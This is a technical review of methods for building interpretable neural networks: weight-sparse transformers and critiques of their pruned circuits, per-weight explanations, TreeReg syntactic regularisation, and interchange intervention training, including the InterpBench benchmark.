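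The published diagram is simpler than what the model does. In the model, the next attention layer repeats and amplifies the depth signal. The team removed this duplicate and scaled up the original to compensate. They checked that the two signals were nearly interchangeable, but warn that using rescaling freely can hide superposition. They also left 48 neurons and 11 attention channels out of the description.

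A third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, another head finds that place by matching the name and copies the type from it. The team calls this account partial. Both this circuit and the bracket counter have so many other connections that the team doubts anyone could find them without knowing the task in advance.

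### The price of sparsity

Lowering the cap on nonzero weights makes a model more readable but less capable. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both its circuits and its predictions. The wider model has more possible positions for those weights, and each neuron has fewer connections. Training for longer on more text also improved the models' predictions, but it generally made their circuits larger.

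The team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for multiplying blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that even specialised hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones.

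They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. When Gao and colleagues announced the work, they said their main goal was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in response how the method would extend to the mechanisms behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper doesn't answer this. Capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case a sparse version would have no simple circuit for them either. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of even the small models remain unexplained.

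### A replication that doubts the circuits

Another researcher repeated the work in 2026 with models trained on simple English stories, and the main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. The researcher counted nodes instead of edges, which removes the advantage that edge counts give sparse models. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but they did badly on several tests of whether they described what the full model does.

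One test used a nonsensical task, in which pruning had to find a circuit that continued a sentence about a named person with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model would have learned this from stories, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. It had evidently built a new mechanism out of the model's parts. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

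Pruning also changed how the model performed parts of genuine tasks. In the full model, a head that helps choose the pronoun attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that compute this attention, so the head attended to every token equally. The head still worked because its values were large only on names. The pruned model also used a node that was negative on questions to tell them from statements. In the full model, that node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

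The most telling test involved pairs of names unlike those in the pruning data. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Every sentence in that data had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second strategy is a shortcut that fails on two male names, where it gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on the shortcut alone. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender pairs, while others generalised well, even though every run used the same model, task and settings.

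These results bear directly on an argument in the original paper. Gao and colleagues conceded that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs. They still argued that replacing activations with averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unnatural activations should harm a model far more often than they help it. But pruning searches a vast number of combinations of ablations for one that gives the right answers, so it can find the rare combinations in which the damage cancels out. The necessity test doesn't rule this out, since a node can be essential to the full model but do a different job there than in the circuit.

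The replication mostly replaced activations with zero, because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. Its author later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The author also says that the results show problems with the pruning procedure and are little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising.

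### Repairing the pruning

Some of the distortion comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, so normalisation amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. In the replication, fixing the rescaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. They also generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this fix is not enough.

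A researcher who works on breaking model weights into simpler components suggested a different fix. The test would ablate many subsets of the parts outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary looking for failures, instead of ablating all of them at once. A circuit that depends on ablations cancelling one another out should then fail, because some subsets will include only some of the ablations that cancel.

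In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied image classifiers and corrected three problems in how circuits are found and compared. Zhang required circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, which rules out finding circuits for things the model doesn't do. Zhang also stopped normalisation from amplifying a circuit more than it would in the full model, and compared circuits only after trimming them to agree with their models equally well. Zhang made the sparse models by removing 70% or 90% of a trained network's weights and then training it further.

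The sparse models' circuits for recognising a class of image were no smaller than the dense model's. A dense circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the circuits of the four main sparse models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Circuits in the 70% sparse models had about a third as many weights as the dense circuits, and those in the 90% sparse models had about a ninth as many. But the sparse models had fewer weights everywhere, so the lower count doesn't show that their decisions had become simpler.

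Zhang also checked that the repaired circuits contained what each class depends on. Zhang took a model damaged by pruning and restored the weights in one class's original circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring as many weights elsewhere. Removing weights from a finished network gives it much less opportunity to reorganise than training it under a cap, so the study doesn't overturn Gao and colleagues' result, but it shows what a stricter comparison of sparse-trained and dense language models would involve.

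### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then gave the most affected passages to a separate language model, which generated up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description was a short Python function, such as one that returns true when the current word is "import" or "from".

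To score a description, they switched the weight off everywhere, then back on only where the description was true. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They also did the reverse, switching the weight on only where the description was false, and called the share restored in this way the inverse. The score combines them:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

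For example, suppose the model's loss is 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 when the weight is active only where the description is true, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.009 when the weight is active only where it is false, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a description that was always true would fully restore the loss without explaining anything about the weight. A random description that is true half the time scores about 0.5.

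The percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | One sample of new text | Reliably, across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (the replication) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (the replication) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported pass rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones in its abstract for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. These match the single-sample results. The stricter test lowered every pass rate, and the dense models' rates fell to almost zero. The two models trained on stories have the same architecture and training text, so they are the fairest comparison, and their pass rates differ about sixfold. Changing the language model that writes the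 descriptions shifted pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models.

Some descriptions add detail to the circuits above. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. Descriptions of this weight based only on the current token failed, with a best score of −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Descriptions that could look back eight tokens reached 0.83. A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine incoming weights, and different ones responded to one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

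The study supports sparse training, and the replication's criticisms don't apply to this evidence. The study changes one weight in an otherwise intact model, so a search has no combination of ablations to exploit. But the descriptions predict only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them only on text like the training text. They conclude that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but this counts the weights that are zero, about 99% of the total. At least 85% of the weights that do something have no reliable description yet. The low rates in dense models are for raw weights, so those models may have other parts that people can read.

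### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Because sparse models cost so much, their practical value may depend on whether they can help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges. They took a trained dense model and trained a sparse model beside it, with a pair of translators before every attention and MLP layer. An encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder turns them back. The training loss has three parts:

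total loss = next-token loss + translation error + disagreement of mixed models with the dense model

A mixed model runs one network up to some layer, translates the activations, and continues in the other. If the two networks represent the same information at each layer, the mixed model should predict the same tokens as the dense model. The number of possible mixed models doubles with every layer, so the team trained only on those that switch networks once.

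They then used the sparse model to steer the dense one. Given code with a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's "quote type" channel to its value for a single-quoted string, translated the change through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. This sharply raised the probability of a single quote. Editing a channel that encodes whether a line begins with a word such as "while" also made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. The team had picked both channels by hand, and successful steering does not show that the dense model's circuit resembles the sparse one. The team suggests training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, which would take less work than explaining a whole model.

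Sparse and dense models can appear to share circuits or not, depending on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with up to 90% of their weights at zero to write steps of formal proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one. The circuits' groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce, but their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a great deal. Many heads had equal scores, though, and most of the overlap in heads disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

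Further training may also make an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) proposes training that removes links between tokens. Ordinary attention gives every token at least a tiny weight, so some information always passes between tokens. The method replaces ordinary attention with a form that can cut a link completely, while requiring the model to predict as well as before.

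Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights themselves. They approximate each dense matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate these units as they would neurons. The method chooses A and B so that their product behaves like W on typical activations, and it needs little data.

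Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and briefly retrained the remaining nonzero values. They compared the result with a model trained sparse from the start that had the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million. The two predicted text almost equally well, with losses of 3.44 and 3.45, but the converted model used 21 million tokens of text and the model trained from the start used 2.9 billion. The 21 million doesn't include the text used to train the original GPT-2.

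On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, ablating the circuit of the model trained sparse from the start hardly hurt the model's performance and sometimes improved it, so those circuits failed the test of necessity that Gao and colleagues' circuits had passed. But only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest OpenAI models, and Yan and colleagues had switched off the cap on activations. The circuits may have failed because the model wasn't sparse enough, so the result doesn't show that circuits in much sparser models would fail too.

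## An added loss for sentence structure

The clusterability penalty and the cap on nonzero weights let training determine what each part of a network does. By contrast, *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) uses an added loss, TreeReg, to make a few of a language model's attention heads represent the grammatical phrases of each sentence. The architecture stays the same, and the trained model runs exactly like an ordinary one.

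The phrases come from a parser, a program that divides a sentence into a tree of smaller and smaller phrases. In "he is very happy now", the phrase "very happy" is part of "is very happy", which is part of "he is very happy". Building up meaning phrase by phrase is meant to help a model handle familiar words in new combinations.

### How the loss scores a phrase

TreeReg treats a phrase as a unit whose meaning depends little on the words around it. Researchers choose some attention heads in one layer and join their outputs at each word into a vector h, scaled to length 1. The model reads from left to right, so h₄ can carry information about "he is very happy" but not about "now". To compare two vectors, the method removes from one of them whatever points along the other:

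orth(x, y) = x − (x·y)y

The length of the remainder, ‖orth(x, y)‖, is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The span contextual independence score of the words from i to j adds two such lengths:

independence(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

For the phrase "is very happy", which covers words 2 to 4, the score compares h₄, the state at the end of the phrase, with h₁, the state just before it. It also compares h₅, the state just after the phrase, with h₄. A high score means that the phrase's vector is nearly perpendicular to its context on both sides.

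The loss then asks where each phrase divides. A split after word q gets the combined score of the two pieces, and the loss compares the parser's split with all the others:

score(q) = independence(i, q) + independence(q+1, j)
split loss = log(sum over q of e^score(q)) − score(parser's q)

This is the same kind of loss as for predicting the next token, except that the scores give probabilities for splits instead of tokens.

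The parser divides "is very happy" after "is". If d(a, b) is the length of the part of hₐ perpendicular to h_b, the two possible splits score:

"is" + "very happy" = d(1,2) + d(2,3) + d(2,4) + d(4,5)
"is very" + "happy" = d(1,3) + d(3,4) + d(3,4) + d(4,5)

If the scores are 3.0 and 2.0, the right split has a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69. Training can widen the gap between the scores, and so separate "is" from "very happy", by making h₂ less like its neighbours or by making h₃ and h₄ more alike. The second change helps because d(3,4) counts twice against the right split.

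The sentence's full loss is the sum of the split losses for "he is very happy now", "he is very happy" and "is very happy", which have four, three and two possible splits. "Very happy" can divide in only one place, so it adds nothing. Nandi and colleagues usually add this sum to the ordinary loss with a weight of 1. They typically apply it to a quarter of the heads in one layer, once every five to twenty training steps. Applying it every ten steps lengthens training by about 25%, not counting the time to parse the text.

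### Reading the tree back

The same scores give a tree for any new sentence. The procedure starts with the whole sentence, chooses the split with the highest score, and repeats this on each piece until only single words remain. For "he is very happy now", a well-trained model should first separate "now", then "he", then "is". Training never scores spans that cut across phrases, so a span such as "fox jumped over" in "the quick brown fox jumped over the river" could have a high score by accident. For this reason, the procedure chooses one split at a time instead of searching for the best tree overall.

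Nandi and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on newswire. They scored the model's trees by F1, which combines the share of recovered phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that are recovered. The trees scored 95.2 against the automatic parser's trees for new text from the same collection, and 88.4 against hand-made trees from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text. A dedicated parser scored 94.7 on the Penn Treebank, but on a set of questions the model scored 91.6 and the dedicated parser 87.7.

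In an ordinary model of the same design, real phrases and other spans had almost identical average independence scores, 0.66 and 0.65. With TreeReg, the averages were 1.29 and 0.98, so the added loss widened the gap between phrases and other spans. An ordinary model may still represent grammar in a way this score doesn't measure.

### What the loss improved

The largest gains came on two small tasks that used sentences generated from an artificial grammar. In one, a four-layer transformer turned statements into questions. "My raven that doesn't sleep does change" should become "does my raven that doesn't sleep change?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin the question with "doesn't". Over four seeds, TreeReg raised average accuracy on the first word from 42.1% to 99.6%, and the models reached their final accuracy after about 43,000 training steps instead of 460,000.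 In the other task, the model changed past-tense sentences to the present, where the verb must agree with its subject rather than with a nearer noun. Average accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.4%. Both tasks suit TreeReg because they were designed so that the correct answer depends on the sentence's tree structure.

For natural text, Nandi and colleagues used two tests of grammar. BLiMP contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. SyntaxGym compares the probabilities a model gives to particular words. After "the keys to the cabinet", for instance, "are" should be more probable than "is". The researchers also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's result, then TreeReg's.

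| Model and training text | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, main training source | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, newswire | 72.2 → 74.8 | 71.9 → 80.0 | 21.6 → 22.3 | 49.1 → 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia | 71.0 → 72.5 | 69.4 → 73.7 | 17.5 → 17.8 | 331.5 → 411.1 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia and some newswire | 71.5 → 74.1 | 67.2 → 76.7 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 53.2 → 50.8 |
| Sheared Llama (1.3 billion parameters), further trained on newswire | 80.7 → 81.9 | 83.9 → 85.5 | 9.24 → 9.41 | 15.2 → 14.3 |

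TreeReg improved grammar scores in every setting. Nandi and colleagues claim gains of up to 3.2 points on BLiMP, but the largest in their results is 2.6. The largest gain on SyntaxGym, 9.5 points, is partly due to a weak baseline. Adding newswire to the Wikipedia text lowered the ordinary model's score by 2.2 points, so TreeReg beat the better of the two ordinary models by 7.3 points.

In their abstract, Nandi and colleagues also claim up to 10% lower perplexity on out-of-distribution text. The best result in the table is 9.2%, for the 16-layer model. The test text, the Penn Treebank, is also newswire, so it isn't very unfamiliar. When the GPT-2 model learned to predict only Wikipedia text, and newswire supplied only the parsed sentences for TreeReg, perplexity on the Penn Treebank rose by 24%. The researchers suspect that the model's internal states for newswire were too poorly trained for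 the loss to organise usefully. Perplexity on the main training source also rose slightly in every setting.

TreeReg reduced the amount of text needed to learn grammar. The 16-layer model trained with TreeReg on half the newswire scored 4.4 points higher on SyntaxGym than the ordinary model trained on all of it. The claim that TreeReg needs "less than half the training data" is based on a curve drawn through results from runs with 10%, 50% and 100% of the text. In another experiment, the models trained on all the text but had parses for only part of it. Parses for 1% of the text were enough to beat the ordinary model.

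The claim about adversarial tests comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nandi and colleagues trained Sheared Llama on a large general dataset for this task, then tested it on MoNLI, a set designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The man does not own a mammal" implies that he does not own a dog, but he could own no dog and still own another mammal. A model that ignored the "not" would get both directions wrong. The training lowered accuracy on MoNLI from 50.3% to 1.9%. With TreeReg, accuracy after training was 43.5%, which is 41.6 points higher than without it, although the abstract gives 41.2. On a second diagnostic set, TreeReg raised accuracy only from 43.1% to 45.8%.

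An accuracy of 1.9% suggests that the ordinary model had learned a consistent shortcut, and TreeReg seems to have prevented most of this. But MoNLI has only two labels, so random guessing would be right half the time. The result is therefore good evidence that TreeReg weakened a harmful shortcut, but no evidence that the model learned to reason correctly about negation.

### Syntax or mere regularisation

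Any extra loss might help through regularisation, by making it harder for a network to fit its training data too closely. To test whether the content of the trees matters, Nandi and colleagues trained the 16-layer model with trees that divided each sentence at random points. It scored 71.8 on SyntaxGym, almost exactly the same as the ordinary model, so the SyntaxGym gain does depend on real syntax. On BLiMP, random trees still produced 1.2 of the 2.6 points gained with real trees. The researchers suggest that BLiMP is less precise because it compares whole sentences, but nearly half the BLiMP gain may instead have nothing to do with grammar. They report no random-tree results for perplexity or language inference, so their strongest evidence of better reliability lacks this control.

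Random trees are also a fairly weak control, because they contain no pattern a model could learn. A tree that follows a fixed but meaningless rule is a stricter comparison. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, used such trees with models that write out a sentence's brackets along with its words. The real tree for "write an essay quickly" is ((write (an essay)) quickly). The left-branching version is (((write an) essay) quickly), and the right-branching version is (write (an (essay quickly))). The left- and right-branching versions both add brackets, which give the model extra steps of computation, but each gives every sentence the same shape.

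On SyntaxGym, a model without trees scored 64.1 and one with real trees scored 73.1. With false trees, the score was 54.2 (left-branching) or 42.5 (right-branching), so extra computation can't explain the gain. However, these models generate the tree explicitly, and each later word depends on the brackets before it. A false tree can therefore do harm that it might not do in TreeReg, where the loss applies to only a few heads. *Transformer Grammars* (2022), which describes similar controls, explains that false trees make its model carry out an unsuitable sequence of operations. Zhao and colleagues found that even real trees scored just 36.0 when written in a way that marked only where phrases end and left the model to predict where they began.

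A tree-shaped architecture seems to help little when the model is given no parses. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) tested a transformer that infers its own trees. Many of the trees looked linguistically meaningless, and the model was only slightly better than an equivalent transformer at detecting grammatical errors. Like the other controls, this result suggests that the gains come from information the parser supplies.

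### Rewarding and suppressing syntactic attention

TreeReg shapes the outputs of attention heads, but a loss can also shape their attention weights. In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024) train these weights in a left-to-right model to reflect the sentence's tree. They report that on SyntaxGym the model significantly outperformed both ordinary transformers and several models that generate many trees in parallel. This supports the idea behind TreeReg that a model can benefit from trees without generating them.

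Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a similar loss to find out whether syntactic attention matters at all. They trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In ordinary training, some of its heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This happens abruptly, and soon afterwards the model's BLiMP score rises. To control the process, they added a term to the loss:

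total loss = word-prediction loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically related words)

For each related pair, the term uses the largest attention weight that links the two words. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. Models trained with constant suppression never developed the more complex grammatical abilities, which is causal evidence that syntactic attention matters during learning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the penalty also keeps a model from attending to some of the most informative words in the sentence, even for purposes unrelated to syntax.

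Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training improved word prediction at first but made it worse later. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, although the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Suppressing it for too long did lasting damage. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy that the model can learn early. If so, forcing every head to follow grammar would be a mistake. TreeReg's best results in the 16-layer model came from applying it to two of the eight heads in layer 12, which left the other six unconstrained.

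### Whether the model uses its tree

Researchers can read a tree from the hidden states, which makes the model easier to inspect, but the model's predictions may not depend on that tree. The two chosen heads could represent the phrases while the model predicts the next word from information in the other heads. The procedure for reading the tree uses the same scores that TreeReg trains, so its success mainly shows that training lowered the loss.

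Nandi and colleagues measured the tree at each layer of the 16-layer model. It was nearly random at layer 1, became steadily more accurate up to layer 12, where they applied the loss, and was nearly random again by layer 16. They conclude that the last layers compute something non-syntactic from the syntactic representations in layer 12. The same pattern would appear if the last layers ignored those representations. The model's grammar improved, so TreeReg changed something useful, but the useful change could be the features that earlier layers learned in order to build the tree.

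Their paper includes no causal test. A simple one would be to ablate the chosen heads and check whether the gains disappear. A more exact one would be an interchange intervention using a sentence with a different tree. Chen and colleagues come closer by intervening on syntactic attention, but they do so during training and don't show that a finished model follows a particular tree. Across ordinary models trained from different seeds, they also found no correlation between how syntactic a model's attention looked and how capable it was.

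Some models that generate trees must also use them to make predictions. In half of the designs that Zhao and colleagues compared, once the model completes a phrase, later steps can't see the words in that phrase, only a single summary of it. With one common design, this improved grammar, raising the SyntaxGym score from 80.1 to 82.4, but made the model worse at other language tasks. Perplexity rose from 20.5 to 24.2, and a score for how closely the model's summaries of news articles matched human ones fell from 20.3 to 16.0. Generating trees also slows the model down. The tree-generating models they timed took 26 to 84 milliseconds per token, compared with 5.6 for an ordinary transformer. TreeReg adds nothing to the running time.

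### Larger models

The largest model that Nandi and colleagues tested with TreeReg was Sheared Llama, which has 1.3 billion parameters. TreeReg raised its score by 1.6 points on SyntaxGym and 1.2 on BLiMP, compared with 8.1 and 2.6 for the 16-layer model. The model's size may not explain the smaller gains. Sheared Llama had already finished its original training when TreeReg was added, and the researchers suspect that what it had already learned was hard to change. It also scored 83.9 on SyntaxGym after further training without TreeReg, which left less room for improvement. The researchers leave training larger models from scratch with TreeReg to future work.

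The paper gives results over several seeds only for the two artificial tasks, so it's hard to tell how reliable such small gains are. When Zhao and colleagues trained one of their models three times, its SyntaxGym scores had a standard deviation of 0.3. If TreeReg's scores vary as little, an eight-point gain is very unlikely to be luck, and even a 1.6-point gain may be real. But 1.6 points would still be a small benefit for a method that needs a good parser, which many languages lack.

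## Training a network to match a causal model

TreeReg trains attention heads to represent a sentence's phrases, but it doesn't test whether the model's predictions depend on these representations. Interchange intervention training includes such a test. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones, and chooses which of the network's activations should stand for each variable. Training then swaps those activations between inputs and penalises the network if its output differs from the causal model's after the same swap. Atticus Geiger and others used such swaps in 2021 to analyse trained networks, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned the analysis into a training method.

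### Swaps as training examples

Suppose a network has to add three numbers, x, y and z, and the causal model first computes S = x + y and then S + z. The researcher assigns S to a group of activations, A. One input, called the base, is (1, 2, 3), and another, called the source, is (4, 5, 6). An interchange intervention runs the network on the base but replaces the values of A with those from a run on the source. The same swap in the causal model sets S to 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12, and training pushes the network to output 12 too. An output of 6 would suggest that the later layers ignore A, and an output of 15 would suggest that A also carries z.

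This swap can't show which two numbers the network adds first. Each source number is 3 larger than the matching base number, so a network that first computed x + z or y + z would also give 12. With the source (4, 6, 9), the three groupings give 13, 15 and 16. Training therefore uses many pairs of inputs:

interchange loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of L(C(b, S from s), N(b, A from s))

Here C is the causal model's output on base b with S taken from source s, and N is the network's output after the matching swap. L is an ordinary loss, such as a classification loss. Researchers usually add this sum to the task loss. Both runs use the weights that produce A, so both affect how training updates those weights.

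Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer:

accuracy = number of pairs (b, s) with matching answers ÷ number of pairs

If the accuracy is 100% over all possible pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues prove that an interchange loss of zero guarantees causal abstraction. But the loss can stay above zero even when the abstraction holds, because a network can give the right answer while assigning it a probability below 1.

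A network can get every ordinary input right and still fail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that reports whether two inputs are both true. It adds two inner neurons and answers "true" if the total exceeds 1:

first neuron = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
second neuron = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

When both inputs are true, the total is 1.05. Suppose we replace the first neuron's value with the one it has when only x₁ is true. This neuron stands for x₁ in the causal model, and x₁ is true in both cases, so the output should stay "true". But the neuron's value falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the total no longer exceeds 1, and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%. A single training step on one of these swaps raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's outputs when nothing is swapped.

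### Three tests on unfamiliar combinations

Geiger and colleagues compared the method with two others that use the same causal model. Multi-task training adds small classifiers that learn to predict each variable from its assigned activations. This makes the information available but doesn't require the network to use it. Data augmentation combines parts of two inputs into a new input and labels it with the causal model's answer.

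In the first task, MNIST-PVR, each image contains four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is between 0 and 3, for example, the answer is the top-right digit. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, so the network must learn to read digits in positions where it has never seen them. The researchers divided an early layer of an image classifier into four quadrants and assigned each quadrant to the digit in that part of the image.

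| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Interchange intervention accuracy on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Interchange, across positions | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Interchange, across positions, and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |

Interchange training worked only when it also moved activations from one quadrant to another. A swap within the top-right quadrant cannot supply a 2, because no training image has one there. Moving a 2 from another quadrant can, and so can moving part of an image, which is probably why augmentation comes within about three points of interchange training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on digits in new positions, with the causal model supplying the answers. The ordinary network already kept the digits largely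 separate on training images, where its interchange intervention accuracy was 88.80%, but this separation did not carry over to the test images.

The second task, ReaSCAN, gives a network a written command and a grid of coloured shapes. The network must output the steps that take an agent to the target shape. The researchers assigned activations to the target's size, colour and shape, and to its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. Each of four tests required something missing from training: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, or sequences of more than ten steps. The table gives the percentage of sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three seeds.

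| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| Interchange | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| Interchange and multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

The combined method was best on every test, but it failed on most new directions and lengths. On longer sequences, its interchange intervention accuracy was only 8.49%, so the causal model poorly predicted the network's behaviour on those inputs.

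MQNLI, the third task, is to classify how two artificial sentences are related. For example, "Every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. Earlier work had reached about 90% accuracy with ordinary training of BERT. Interchange training reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy when the researchers assigned the variable to layer 6 or later. Data augmentation gave perfect answers, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. This is the clearest evidence that interchange training does more than improve accuracy. Augmentation is enough here for a user who only needs accuracy, but it doesn't put the variable where the user can find and change it.

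### Networks with known circuits

Researchers who build tools for finding circuits need networks whose circuits they already know. They can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new transformers to match the compiled ones. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

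Ordinary interchange training wasn't strict enough for this. It never intervenes on activations that stand for no variable, and Gupta and colleagues found that these often affected the output. In the addition example, suppose two unassigned neurons both hold x, and a later layer adds one and subtracts the other. They cancel out on every ordinary input and every swap of S, so the interchange loss can be zero. But if only one of them takes its value from the source (4, 5, 6), the answer changes by 3. A second loss penalises such changes:

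strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of L(correct answer for b, N(b, U from s))

U is a component, such as an attention head, that has no assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the model's answer matched the program's after every sampled swap of an assigned component, and no sampled swap of an unassigned component changed the answer. The loss covers swaps of only one unassigned component at a time, so it could miss two components that affect the answer only when both are swapped.

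The resulting circuits are not perfectly isolated. Replacing the activations of unassigned components with their averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) did. An unassigned component can add the same amount on every input in the task. Swapping or averaging its activations preserves that amount, while zero ablation removes it. The amount may also start to vary on inputs outside the task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

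On these models, ACDC, which looks for circuits by intervening on connections, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests could not separate the two. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the losing method relies on gradients and the models had very small ones, possibly because they were trained to a perfect score. Each model also performs only one small task, so success on the benchmark doesn't show that a method would work on a large language model.

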